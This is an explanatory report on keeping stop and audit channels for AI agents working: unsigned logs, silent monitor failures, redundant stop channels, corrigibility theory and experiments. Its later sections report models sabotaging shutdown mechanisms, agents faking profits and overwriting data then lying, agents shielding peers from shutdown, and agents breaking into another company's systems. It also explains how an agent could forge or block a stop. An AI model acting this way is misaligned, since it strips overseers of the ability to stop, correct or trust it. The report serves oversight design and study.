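A gap in the records makes it harder to show that agents behaved well than to show that they behaved badly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) considers a firm's claim that its agent had a person's approval for every email with an attachment that it sent outside the firm in March. One authenticated email of this kind sent without approval contradicts the claim, even if many other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every such email and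 that each one was approved. If records are missing and the surviving ones don't establish a violation, the claim is undecidable.

The rule is stricter when the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval. A missing approval counts against the firm only if the log that should contain it is complete for the relevant period. In the teaching example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, the firm lost one hour of the approval server's log when it moved its storage. The agent sent an email during that hour, and nobody can now tell whether a person had approved it.

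Nothing in an unsigned log entry proves that it is genuine, but a record kept by someone else may confirm it. The firm's mail gateway keeps its own record of every delivery, including a hash of the attachment. In the data centre, the database server's log could confirm an agent's unsigned entry about a deletion. When records are not sealed, Sardianos and colleagues would let investigators form hypotheses but not present findings. They would require independent witnesses in different organisations to agree before investigators name a company as responsible.

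A signature doesn't guarantee that a log contains enough information to establish what happened, either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes one agent that reads confidential information about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. A perfectly preserved list of the two actions may give reason to suspect a leak, but it can't establish one unless it also records where the messages' content came from. Janssen plans to test his criterion with panels of experts but reports no results yet.

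During an incident, operators have to act on less proof than a court would require. They can treat unsigned records much as they would treat unsigned commands, as grounds for restricting an agent but not for releasing one. Pausing the agents is reasonable if unsigned entries record mass deletions, because a mistaken pause is usually easy to reverse. Unsigned entries that show normal activity are not a reason to restart paused agents. An intruder could still forge alarming entries to provoke a halt, which is the same drawback as obeying forged stop commands.

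### Monitors that fail without an alarm

Automated monitors check records or outputs that people don't have time to read, and they can fail without any attack. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's study of his own AI agent system, documents ten silent failures of a monitor built to find silent failures.

In earlier work on the same system, a person reading the output found about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. Wu therefore built an observer to do some of this reading. It uses five fixed rules to find text that suggests a failure, such as an error code in the middle of an analysis. If a rule matches, a language model judges the text and has to quote its evidence word for word. The observer discards any quotation it can't find in the original.

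In offline tests, the fixed rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of the four texts without failures, but they missed all four failures of a new kind. Of the 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, 16 left no text for the observer to read. The observer raised no alarms during 12 observed days of live operation. Wu doesn't count this as a success, because there may have been nothing to catch.

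The observer's own failures were mostly mundane. For five days, it scanned three disabled jobs and logged success each time. The switch meant to put its verdicts into effect wasn't connected. For about two months, its tests added invented failures to its production records. It also read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text broke off mid-word. If it had failed to save its daily report, it would still have recorded the status as "ok".

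Running the observer normally revealed none of the ten faults. Wu found them by auditing the code, checking the connections before switching the observer on, and reading its output sceptically. Later audits found similar faults elsewhere in the system. A program that verified a hash-chained log returned "ok" when the whole log had been deleted, presumably because an empty chain has no broken links. An alert for a total model failure searched for a phrase that the monitored program never wrote, and it passed its test only because the test supplied the phrase.

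Wu studied one system, which he designed and ran himself. An AI model helped him build the observer and write the paper, and no independent reviewer labelled the incidents. The count of ten is therefore weak evidence of how often monitors fail elsewhere. The kinds of failure are more informative. Most occurred in file paths, settings and reporting rather than in the detection rules, so testing the rules alone could not have found them.

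For the same reason, a heartbeat from a monitor is weak evidence that it works, since Wu's observer kept logging success while it read the wrong files. A better check is to send a harmless but forbidden action through the live system, say every ten minutes, and to treat a missing alarm as a monitor failure. The 300 agents could still complete about 3,000 actions before a missed test revealed a dead monitor. The test entries need a label, or they will contaminate the records as Wu's did. An intruder who controls the monitor and can recognise the tests could also let those alarms through and suppress the rest. (Several monitors voting may help, if they don't all fail together.)

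### Which work can continue?

An action can continue with only an unsigned log if operators could undo it and confirm it from a separate record, and if it doesn't affect the means of oversight. If there is no log, or no working monitor, far fewer actions can continue.

| Work | Log unsigned but still recording | No log, or no working monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop commands and other restrictions | Continue | Continue |
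| Reading non-confidential files, drafting text, running code in an isolated test environment | Continue | Finish the current action, then pause |
| Edits to files whose earlier versions a separate system keeps | Continue, and review afterwards | Wait |
| Payments, permanent deletions, messages to people outside the company | Wait | Wait |
| Starting agents, or changing permissions, keys, log settings or monitors | Wait | Wait |

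If the signer in the data centre failed, most of the agents that write code could keep working. Those that answer customers could draft replies but not send them, and the 300 agents could not delete records. This would disrupt much less work than halting all 10,000 agents. An attacker who deleted the signing key would gain little, because agents cannot take the most harmful actions without signatures.

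A person could release an urgent payment by approving it individually, but the approval may depend on the same broken key store as the log. The operators would then have to confirm the approval another way, such as by calling a known phone number, and keep a written record.

The fallback also needs a time limit. In four hours, the agents could produce up to 2.4 million unsigned entries, far more than anyone could check afterwards. If the signer is still broken after four hours, the remaining work should pause too. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the data centre on unsigned records indefinitely by repeatedly breaking the signer.

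## How far can redundancy remove the choice?

If the data centre had a second log signer, the first could break without leaving any entries unsigned. Redundancy means having more components than a job needs, so that the job continues when some fail. Redundancy for stop commands has to guard against two opposite errors. A failure to stop on demand occurs when an operator sends a genuine stop command and the AI system keeps running. A false stop occurs when a fault or a forgery halts the system without an order from an authorised person.

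### Either, both, or two of three

Suppose several stop channels, each with its own line and signature checker, lead to a relay that controls the agents' access to their tools. Each channel misses 1% of genuine stop commands. When nobody has ordered a stop, each has a 1% chance of signalling one at any given moment. For now, assume the channels fail independently.

With two channels and a relay that triggers on a signal from either, a genuine command fails only if both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a false signal on either channel halts the agents, so the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the relay needs both signals, the chance of a missed command is about 2% and the chance of a false stop is 0.01%.

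With three channels and a relay that needs any two, a genuine command fails if two or three channels miss it:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

A false stop now takes two false signals at once, so it has the same probability.

| Arrangement | Failure to stop on demand | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

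Two channels only trade one error for the other, whereas two of three makes both errors more than 30 times rarer than with a single channel. (The votes of Guillotine's administrators follow the same arithmetic.)

### When one cause breaks every channel

The calculation fails if one event can disable several channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The usual way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with the others. If β is 10%, each channel's 1% divides into 0.9% that affects it alone and 0.1% that hits all three together. Two of three then fails to stop with probability

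3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ + 0.001 ≈ 0.12%,

which is about four times worse than before. About four fifths of this comes from the shared 0.1%, which extra channels cannot reduce.

| Arrangement | Failure to stop, all causes separate | Failure to stop, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.10% |

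Stop channels for AI agents can easily share much more than 10% of their failures. If three checkers rely on the same signing key, they all reject the operator's commands when the key's certificate expires, and they all accept a thief's commands if he copies the key. If they run in one cloud account, suspending the account shuts down all three, and an intruder who signs in as the administrator controls all three. If they run the same software, a bad update can crash them all, and a flaw in the signature check can make them all accept the same forged command.

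Giving each of the three channels its own key forces a thief to steal two keys and lets operators lose one without losing control. But if a single console holds all three keys, an intruder only has to break into that console.

Frequent testing reduces the shared part more than extra channels do. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out formulas from an international standard for safety electronics. For both "either of two" and "two of three", shared faults that nobody has noticed contribute

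β × λ × (T/2 + r),

where λ is how often a channel develops such a fault, T is the time between tests and r is the repair time. The T/2 appears because a hidden fault lasts, on average, half the interval before a test finds it.

If a channel develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, tests are yearly and repairs are quick, the channel is unavailable 1% of the time and the shared part is 0.1%, as above. Monthly tests cut the shared part to about 0.008%. With yearly tests, going from three channels to five would only reduce the total from 0.12% to 0.10%. Tests can still miss some faults, such as a certificate that is valid today but expires tomorrow.

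### How much do real channels share?

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. They suggest raising the β assumed in an industry handbook from 5% to 12% for emergency and process shutdown valves, from 7% to 15% for gas and fire detectors, and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers. They conclude that earlier predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic.

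These numbers are rough. Of 54 hidden failures in level sensors, 13 occurred in three shared events, and three ways of estimating β from the same data give 13%, 18% and 24%. Some facilities had no shared failures of a given type while others had many. Hauge and colleagues suggest values of β from 11% to 20% for the main equipment groups, so 10% may be too low even for industrial equipment. They also left out logic units, the part of a safety system most like a signature checker, and their study cannot provide a figure for software.

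Its account of how failures spread is easier to transfer. A shared failure needs a root cause, such as a calibration mistake, and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it, such as one technician who calibrates all the sensors on a tank. Engineers can remove either one. An expired certificate is a root cause, and using the same certificate in three checkers is a coupling factor.

In one case, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. They all drew power from one hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after an overhaul. Hauge and colleagues would ideally treat a shared part like this as a separate source of failure and not include it in β. By the same logic, if three checkers depend on one key store that is down 1% of the time, the arrangement fails at least 1% of the time, and the two extra checkers are almost useless.

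### Pooling the spares

A satellite can't carry many spare parts, so it matters how its functions share them. Huang and colleagues designed their delayed fallback for a satellite whose cipher modules have all failed, and they also propose a way to postpone that failure. In their simulation, a satellite has three functions that each need a working cipher module. Each function usually has two modules of its own, but in the pooled arrangement any function can use any of the six.

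If three modules have failed, the pool still has three left, which is enough. With separate pairs, the satellite survives only if each pair has lost exactly one module, which is true of 8 of the 20 possible combinations. In the other 12, one function has no working module while another has a spare. If four modules have failed, neither arrangement works. Pooling is therefore never worse, provided that the equipment connecting the pool doesn't fail.

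Huang and colleagues draw each module's lifetime independently from a Weibull distribution, a standard model in reliability engineering, with shape 0.6 and scale 10 years. The probability that a module still works after t years is

R(t) = e^(−(t/10)^0.6).

A shape below 1 means that a module becomes less likely to fail the longer it lasts. On these assumptions, the gain from pooling peaks at 23 percentage points near year 4.5, when the probability that all three functions still work is about 49% with separate pairs and a little over 72% with the pool. By year 10, these probabilities have fallen to about 22% and 39%.

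So even the pooled satellite will probably need its fallback within ten years. The simulation also leaves out common-cause failures, such as a software error in the calls to the modules, which Huang and colleagues list as a way to lose every module at once. The pool also adds a shared part, a router that carries all the satellite's management traffic. In a data centre, engineers can replace a failed module before the next one breaks, so a pool of independent spares is far more effective there than in orbit.

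### When a member sends different messages

A vote among channels works only if every part of the system that counts the votes receives the same ones. A compromised component can send "stop" to one part and "keep running" to another. Some agents might then halt while others carry on, possibly without the reviewers that were supposed to check their work.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this problem as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. It shows that three members cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them behaves arbitrarily. Suppose a console sends orders to two gates, A and B, each of which controls half the agents. The console tells gate A to stop its agents, but gate B reports that the console told it to keep its agents running. Gate A cannot tell whether gate B is faulty or the console sent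 two different orders. It has to obey the console, because the console may be sound. Gate B has to do the same for the same reason, so a faulty console can stop half the agents and leave the other half running.

A third gate solves this. Each gate passes on the message it received and follows the majority of the three reports. If one gate is faulty, the two sound gates outvote it. If the console is faulty, all three gates have the same reports and reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f arbitrarily faulty members requires at least 3f + 1 members. This result assumes that messages arrive unaltered and that the receiver can identify each sender and detect a missing message.

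Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because a gate can no longer misreport a sound console's order, and a console that signs two different orders can be identified by its signatures. Signature checking therefore lets a small group tolerate faults that would otherwise require a larger one. But if the checking fails, a console and two gates are too few to tolerate the one faulty member they could tolerate before.

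Voting cannot fully replace integrity either. A faulty member that could impersonate a sound one would get two votes, so Lamport and colleagues recommend fixed lines between members instead of a switched network. Their method also needs a default order for a gate that receives nothing. The default in their story is to retreat, but for AI agents somebody still has to choose between halting and carrying on.

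### Safety and liveness

Real networks also delay messages, so a member that has not answered may be broken or just slow. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a voting system for these conditions and separated two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means, roughly, that the system accepts nothing wrong, and liveness means that something right eventually gets through. For an oversight channel, safety corresponds closely to integrity, and liveness is a weaker form of availability.

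Their system needs 3f + 1 members even though it uses signatures. Out of n members, f may never answer, so the group has to be able to act on n − f answers. But the silent members may only be slow, in which case f of those who did answer could be faulty. That leaves n − 2f sound answers, which must outnumber the f faulty ones:

n − 2f > f, so n > 3f.

With four members, the group can act on three answers, at least two of which are sound.

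Castro and Liskov's protocol guarantees safety however long messages take, but it guarantees liveness, meaning that commands are eventually carried out, only if delays don't keep growing. An attacker who slows the network therefore can't make the group accept a forged command but can postpone a genuine one. That works well for releases, but a delayed stop may come too late. The 300 agents that were deleting customer records would complete 3,000 more actions during a ten-minute delay.

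The limit on faulty members is useful only if members fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each member different software and a different operating system, root password and administrator. Even separately written programs may fail together because many developers make similar mistakes in the same tricky places, as muratbuffalo points out in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of Castro and Liskov's paper. Work from 2026, including Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* and *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, applies similar conditions to AI models that approve actions and may err together.

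### A power switch behind the network command

A different kind of channel helps more than another copy of the same one. Behind the signed network command, the data centre could have a switch that cuts the electricity to the agents' machines by hand. If the network command fails 1% of the time and nobody manages to reach the switch in time on 5% of occasions, both fail together only 0.05% of the time, provided that the causes are separate. The switch can also only restrict the agents, so a false use of it cannot release anything. (The machines must stay halted when the power returns, or switching it off and on again would become an unsigned restart.)

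A backup of this kind worked at the Salem nuclear plant in the United States on 25 February 1983. The reactor had two trip breakers in series, and opening either one should have shut it down, but neither opened when the automatic signal arrived. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* reports that operators shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, with a manual command that used separate relays inside the same breakers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed improper maintenance of the relays that received the automatic signal, according to its *Issue 75*.

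The same double failure had already happened three days earlier. Operators had shut the reactor down by hand within seconds. The investigation concentrated on why they had done so and, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, didn't reveal that both breakers had failed. A good backup can therefore hide the fault that made it necessary. If operators in a data centre have to use the power switch, they should find out why the network command failed before they restart the agents.

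NRC staff later supported a separate way of interrupting power in reactor shutdown systems, citing possible common-cause failure. According to an NRC record of a review meeting, W. Kerr asked how adding a different shutdown system would address a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. His question also applies to AI. If the team that let the signing certificate expire also maintains the power switch, it may not have tested the switch for years.

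Diversity has other limits. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians become less familiar with each type of equipment as a site adds more types, which can introduce human error. *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025) calculates that allowing for differences between channels lowers the effective β by 4% to 28%. That would reduce a β of 10% to between 7.2% and 9.6%, a modest improvement. A power switch differs from a network command far more than two brands of sensor differ from each other, but only if the switch is separate from the network command. It isn't separate if operators control both through the same cloud account, and it may not stop anything if it leaves the backup batteries connected.

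The switch also exposes the agents to a different group of people. A remote attacker can't use it, but a disgruntled employee or a technician who mistakes it for something else can. If 50 people can reach the switch and each has a 0.1% chance a year of using it wrongly, the chance of at least one false stop is about 5% a year. A cover would prevent many accidents but wouldn't deter a disgruntled employee. Requiring two people with separate keys would make accidents and sabotage less likely, but it would also lead to more failures to stop the agents at night, when only one keyholder may be in the building.

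### Counting a dead channel

Even with two-of-three voting, engineers must choose a fallback for when one channel visibly fails. The relay can count the dead channel as a vote to stop, so that either remaining channel can halt the agents, or as a vote to keep running, so that a stop needs both. If the channels fail independently, the first rule raises the chance of a false stop from 0.03% to 2%, and the second raises the chance of a failure to stop by the same amount.

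If a second channel stops working, the first rule halts the agents immediately (close and halt). Under the second rule, the remaining channel can never stop them (close and run). The relay could also ignore dead channels and obey the last working one, but an attacker who can silence two channels would then choose which channel the relay obeys. Castro and Liskov describe a similar weakness in older voting systems, where an attacker could delay non-faulty members until the group excluded them as faulty. Delaying a member is generally easier than taking control of it.

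Redundancy does reduce how often the last fallback is used, and so how much disruption it causes. A single checker that is down 1% of the time leaves the channel unprotected for about 88 hours a year. Adding a second, independent checker would reduce this to 53 minutes, or to about nine and a half hours if the two share 10% of their failures. Halting all 10,000 agents whenever no checker works is much easier to accept for nine and a half hours a year than for 88.

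More than 90% of those nine and a half hours would come from shared causes, such as a lost key or a suspended account. The last fallback therefore has to work without anything the checkers share, or it will usually fail when they do. The estimate covers only accidental failures. An attacker who can break the shared part can trigger the fallback at any time, however many spares there are.

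## What if the AI itself has reason to break, block or forge the channel?

The attacker who triggers the fallback could be one of the AI agents the channel is meant to control. Even if it doesn't fear being switched off, such an agent has a reason to interfere with the channel whenever that would help it achieve the goal set by its training or instructions, and a stop command usually gets in the way of that goal.

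### What a correctable agent would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They list four minimum conditions:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
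4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, and any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

The third condition applies to a broken signature checker. An agent that notices the fault should report it, which is safer than repairing it because an agent with permission to change the checker could also break it. To report the fault, the agent only needs a way to send a message that doesn't pass through the checker.

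Soares and colleagues argue that a utility maximiser, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score on some fixed measure, would by default resist correction, because it can't add to its score after a shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a task is worth 10 points and being shut down first is worth 0. The operators will shut the agent down with probability 20% unless it blocks the channel, which loses it 1 point. Leaving the channel alone yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average and blocking it yields 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it.

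The programmers could award points for shutting down when ordered. In this example, an award of more than 5 points removes the agent's incentive to block the channel. But with an award of more than 10, the agent does better by getting itself stopped than by doing its work. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise more generally, and warn that an agent with too large an award might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press the button.

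As a remedy for simple cases, they suggest making the award equal to the most the agent could score if it kept running. With an award of 10 points, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. However, it also has no reason to repair a channel that breaks by accident. It can expect 10 points if it leaves the channel broken, but only 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2 if it loses 1 point by making the repair. An indifferent agent would therefore fail the third condition.

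Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for tampering don't solve the problem either. The agent would still gain by finding a way to influence its programmers that doesn't count as tampering under the definition it was given. The researchers would rather build a system that never searches for such ways, but none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

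Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a positive reason for a machine to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot aims to do what is most valuable to a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

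Suppose the human stops the robot exactly when its action would do more harm than good. Waiting for the human's decision is then never worse than acting immediately, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would do more harm than good. The robot benefits from the off switch because the human's decision gives it information it lacked about the action's effects.

A stop caused by lightning would not give the robot this information. If lightning halts the robot half the time regardless of what it is about to do, waiting is worth half as much as acting, and the robot does at least as well by acting immediately or switching itself off.

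The human also has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because its task is clear and the child can't judge its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) summarises the result as showing that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off when it is too certain of what a human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

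### Lost stops and forged stops

Forged stops, like lightning, are unrelated to whether the action is harmful. The game can be extended, with numbers invented for illustration, to compare forged stops with lost ones. Suppose an agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Deferring to an operator who knows which case applies yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because the operator stops the harmful action and allows the good one.

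If the channel loses a genuine stop with probability b, and the agent then goes ahead, deferring yields 8 − 4b. Even if the channel loses every stop, deferring yields 4, the same as acting without asking.

Now suppose that genuine stops always arrive, but the AI also receives a forged stop with probability f when it defers. A forged stop doesn't change the outcome for a harmful action, because the operator would have stopped it anyway, but it does prevent a good one. Deferring then yields 8 × (1 − f), which is worse than acting if f is greater than 0.5.

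| Channel | Value of deferring | Value of acting without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly | 8 | 4 |
| Loses half of genuine stops | 6 | 4 |
| Loses all genuine stops | 4 | 4 |
| Brings a forged stop in a quarter of cases | 6 | 4 |
| Brings a forged stop in three quarters of cases | 2 | 4 |

In this model, forged stops can undermine the agent's reason to defer. Lost stops can't do this alone, but they reduce how many forgeries the agent can tolerate. If the two faults are independent, deferring yields (1 − f) × (8 − 4b), where f is the share of cases in which the agent receives a forged stop and b is the share of genuine stops that are lost. When half of genuine stops are lost, the agent does better by acting than by deferring if it receives a forged stop in more than a third of cases.

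An agent more confident that acting is safe would defer only at a lower f. If it put the chance of harm at 2% instead of 20%, acting would yield 9.4 and deferring would yield 9.8 when f is zero, so acting would be better once f exceeded about 4%.

The result also depends on what the agent must do when it receives no message. If it may act only after receiving an approval, a lost approval prevents a good action just as a forged stop does, and deferring yields 8 × (1 − b). Halting an agent when the channel goes silent protects people from an agent they cannot reach, but frequent false halts give the agent a reason to look for a way around the approval requirement.

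All of this assumes that the agent cares only about what is valuable to the operator, that the operator always judges correctly, and that the only loss from a stop is the action it prevents. It also assumes that the agent knows how often stops are forged but can't tell which ones are. An agent with a different goal might have a reason to avoid genuine stops, however rare forgeries were.

Arguably, an agent should never judge whether a stop is genuine. If it ignored stops whenever it believed most were forged, an attacker could make it ignore genuine ones by flooding it with false ones. It could also make this mistake without an attacker, by misjudging the evidence. This is a good reason to put the signature check in a gate outside the agent, which cuts off the agent's tools whatever it believes. But an agent that expects mostly forged stops would then have a reason to disable the gate, so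 operators still need to keep forgeries rare.

### An AI that aims to be shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work for as long as it fails to get shut down. Earlier researchers had proposed similar ideas.

Conitzer would run the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are software environments that limit what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape it and reach a simple shutdown button. For example, visiting one particular website could open the inner sandbox, and an AI that gained unrestricted web access would then use that access to shut itself down.

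An AI with this goal has a motive to trigger its own stop. On an ordinary oversight channel, it might forge a stop command, or break the signature checker if that would halt it. A stop-only fallback would make forgery easier, because the stop command would not need a signature. An AI stopping itself this way does little harm to safety, and the designers may have intended it. But it would make the AI unreliable, and Conitzer warns that people might come to depend on an AI that one day finds out how to shut itself down.

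The AI might also do more than press the button. It could postpone its shutdown while it changed the world to make success more certain, or launch other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off. Conitzer sketches a proof that his scheme would prevent dangerous AI, but it needs four assumptions:

- Before an AI becomes dangerous, it can already escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI at that intermediate level before they try a stronger one.
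- That AI does escape and press the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong". The last one depends on the developers, who might be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

### Do current models let people stop them?

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen language models the simple task of solving a series of maths problems in an environment where a shutdown mechanism could interrupt them before they finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the mechanism to complete the task.

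OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which takes a sceptical view of the experiment. Clearer instructions reduced resistance. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was told to allow a shutdown even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

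Perez concludes that an instruction to allow shutdown is only one more factor in the model's decision. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing orders, than when it was in the user's message.

One explanation is that the models had learned to finish tasks and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that when researchers asked the models to explain themselves, many admitted the interference and said they had needed to complete the task. But some claimed to have followed their instructions when they had done the opposite, so the models' explanations are weak evidence of the cause.

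*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the experiment involved no significant harm. It also argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Resistance fell sharply when the instructions were clearer, which suggests that conflicting orders explain much of the behaviour, although ambiguity alone can hardly explain a rate of 67%. In a replication published by BlueDot Impact, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. The original researchers had reported 23.4% for the same model and condition, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

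Other experiments suggest logs may be at risk too. Perez describes a case study in which AI agents with financial duties were threatened with dismissal. They reported nonexistent profits, replaced the original data that would have exposed them, and lied about it when questioned.

### When the agent can check the signature

A model may ignore a stop request because it would rather finish its task or because it doubts who sent the request. To help separate the two, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave agents a way to verify the sender. They inserted a signed stop request partway through recordings of agents doing software work, then tested whether a model would stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a controller outside its task environment to check the signature. The 63,000 tests combined seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six versions of the request and ten positions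 in each recording.

The models usually complied. They failed to in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of software tasks, and in 1.4% of tests on sessions recorded with real developers. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the controller had confirmed the signature, so the lack of a check can't explain those failures.

In earlier runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as unsigned plain text, so the agents couldn't check who sent them. They also planted stop orders in files and query results that the agents read. An agent should ignore these planted orders because they don't come from its operator. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

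| Model | Failed to obey a genuine stop, with signature check | Failed to obey a genuine stop, without check | Obeyed a planted stop, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
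| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a check on who sent a stop request, the models that best resisted planted requests tended to ignore more genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the planted ones, while Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted requests but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request. A working integrity check can therefore improve availability, because a cautious agent no longer has to guess who sent the request.

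This suggests a risk for stop-only fallback. If the data centre's signature checker failed and the operator's unsigned order reached the agents only as text, the models most wary of impostors would be among the most likely to ignore it. The order should therefore go to a gate that cuts off the agents' tools. Operators also need to confirm the halt independently, because in 77% of the failures without a check, the agent neither stopped nor announced a refusal.

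The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signatures. The runs with the check tested ten positions per task instead of one. The agents in those runs were also told about a trusted operator and reminded that the order was signed, which may explain part of the improvement. On the two benchmarks, every completed check confirmed the request, so the main tests don't show what an agent does when its verifier is broken. The agents also had no way to prevent a request from arriving.

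Some of the failures look more like misunderstanding than resistance. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the failures with a classified reason came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. One version of the request told the agent it had used 95% of its token budget and ordered it to stop. Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A stop command should therefore not give a reason that an agent could mistake for a deadline.

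The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two AI judges easily identified the benchmark transcripts as tests, but rated the developer sessions and transcripts from real use about equally likely to be tests. The 1.4% rate from the developer sessions may therefore be a better guide to ordinary work, although it too covers only software tasks.

### Agents that protect other agents

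Oversight becomes harder when agents can interfere with attempts to stop other agents. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026), Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that agents that would each accept correction on their own can become collectively incorrigible when they account for each other's behaviour.

Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models for this kind of interference in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026). Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. According to the German trade publication etailment (*KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche*, 2026), the researchers gave the agents no task to complete before the shutdown and only asked them to explore their environment. An unfinished task therefore can't explain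 the result.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| The shutdown seems more final | Increases |
| More agents take part | Increases |
| Instructions forbid interference | Falls, but continues |
| The agent to be shut down is a stranger | Falls |
| Shutdown appears to be routine | Falls considerably |
| The agents have an unrelated task | Almost disappears |
| The agents' task itself triggers the shutdown | Increases again |

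One interpretation, supported by the lower rate for strangers, is that models tend to protect their partners. Researchers at the University of California had already reported similar behaviour. Their possible explanations, described in Fortune (2026), are that the models are imitating how people protect each other or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has also documented agents that gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group.

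Another possible explanation is that agents with nothing to do except explore will experiment with anything conspicuous, including a shutdown mechanism. This would explain why an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference. If it is right, the 38.3% rate is weak evidence about how the busy agents in the data centre would behave. The two explanations could both be true. Financial Express cautions that the study does not show that AI systems would resist a shutdown in the real world.

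Even so, operators shouldn't rely on one agent to stop another. An orchestrator that has to pass on its own shutdown could fail to do so, and a reviewing agent could fail to report a partner that needs stopping. It is safer to send each stop directly to the gates that control the sub-agents' tools. Routine shutdowns are another easy precaution, and they would also test the channel.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

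In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later admitted that nothing had been monitoring the model that escaped. The incident shows that agents can cross a security boundary in practice, and that an oversight channel is of little use if nobody knows there is a reason to send a stop command. Agents that can break into another company's systems might also be able to attack a signature checker or key store on their own network.

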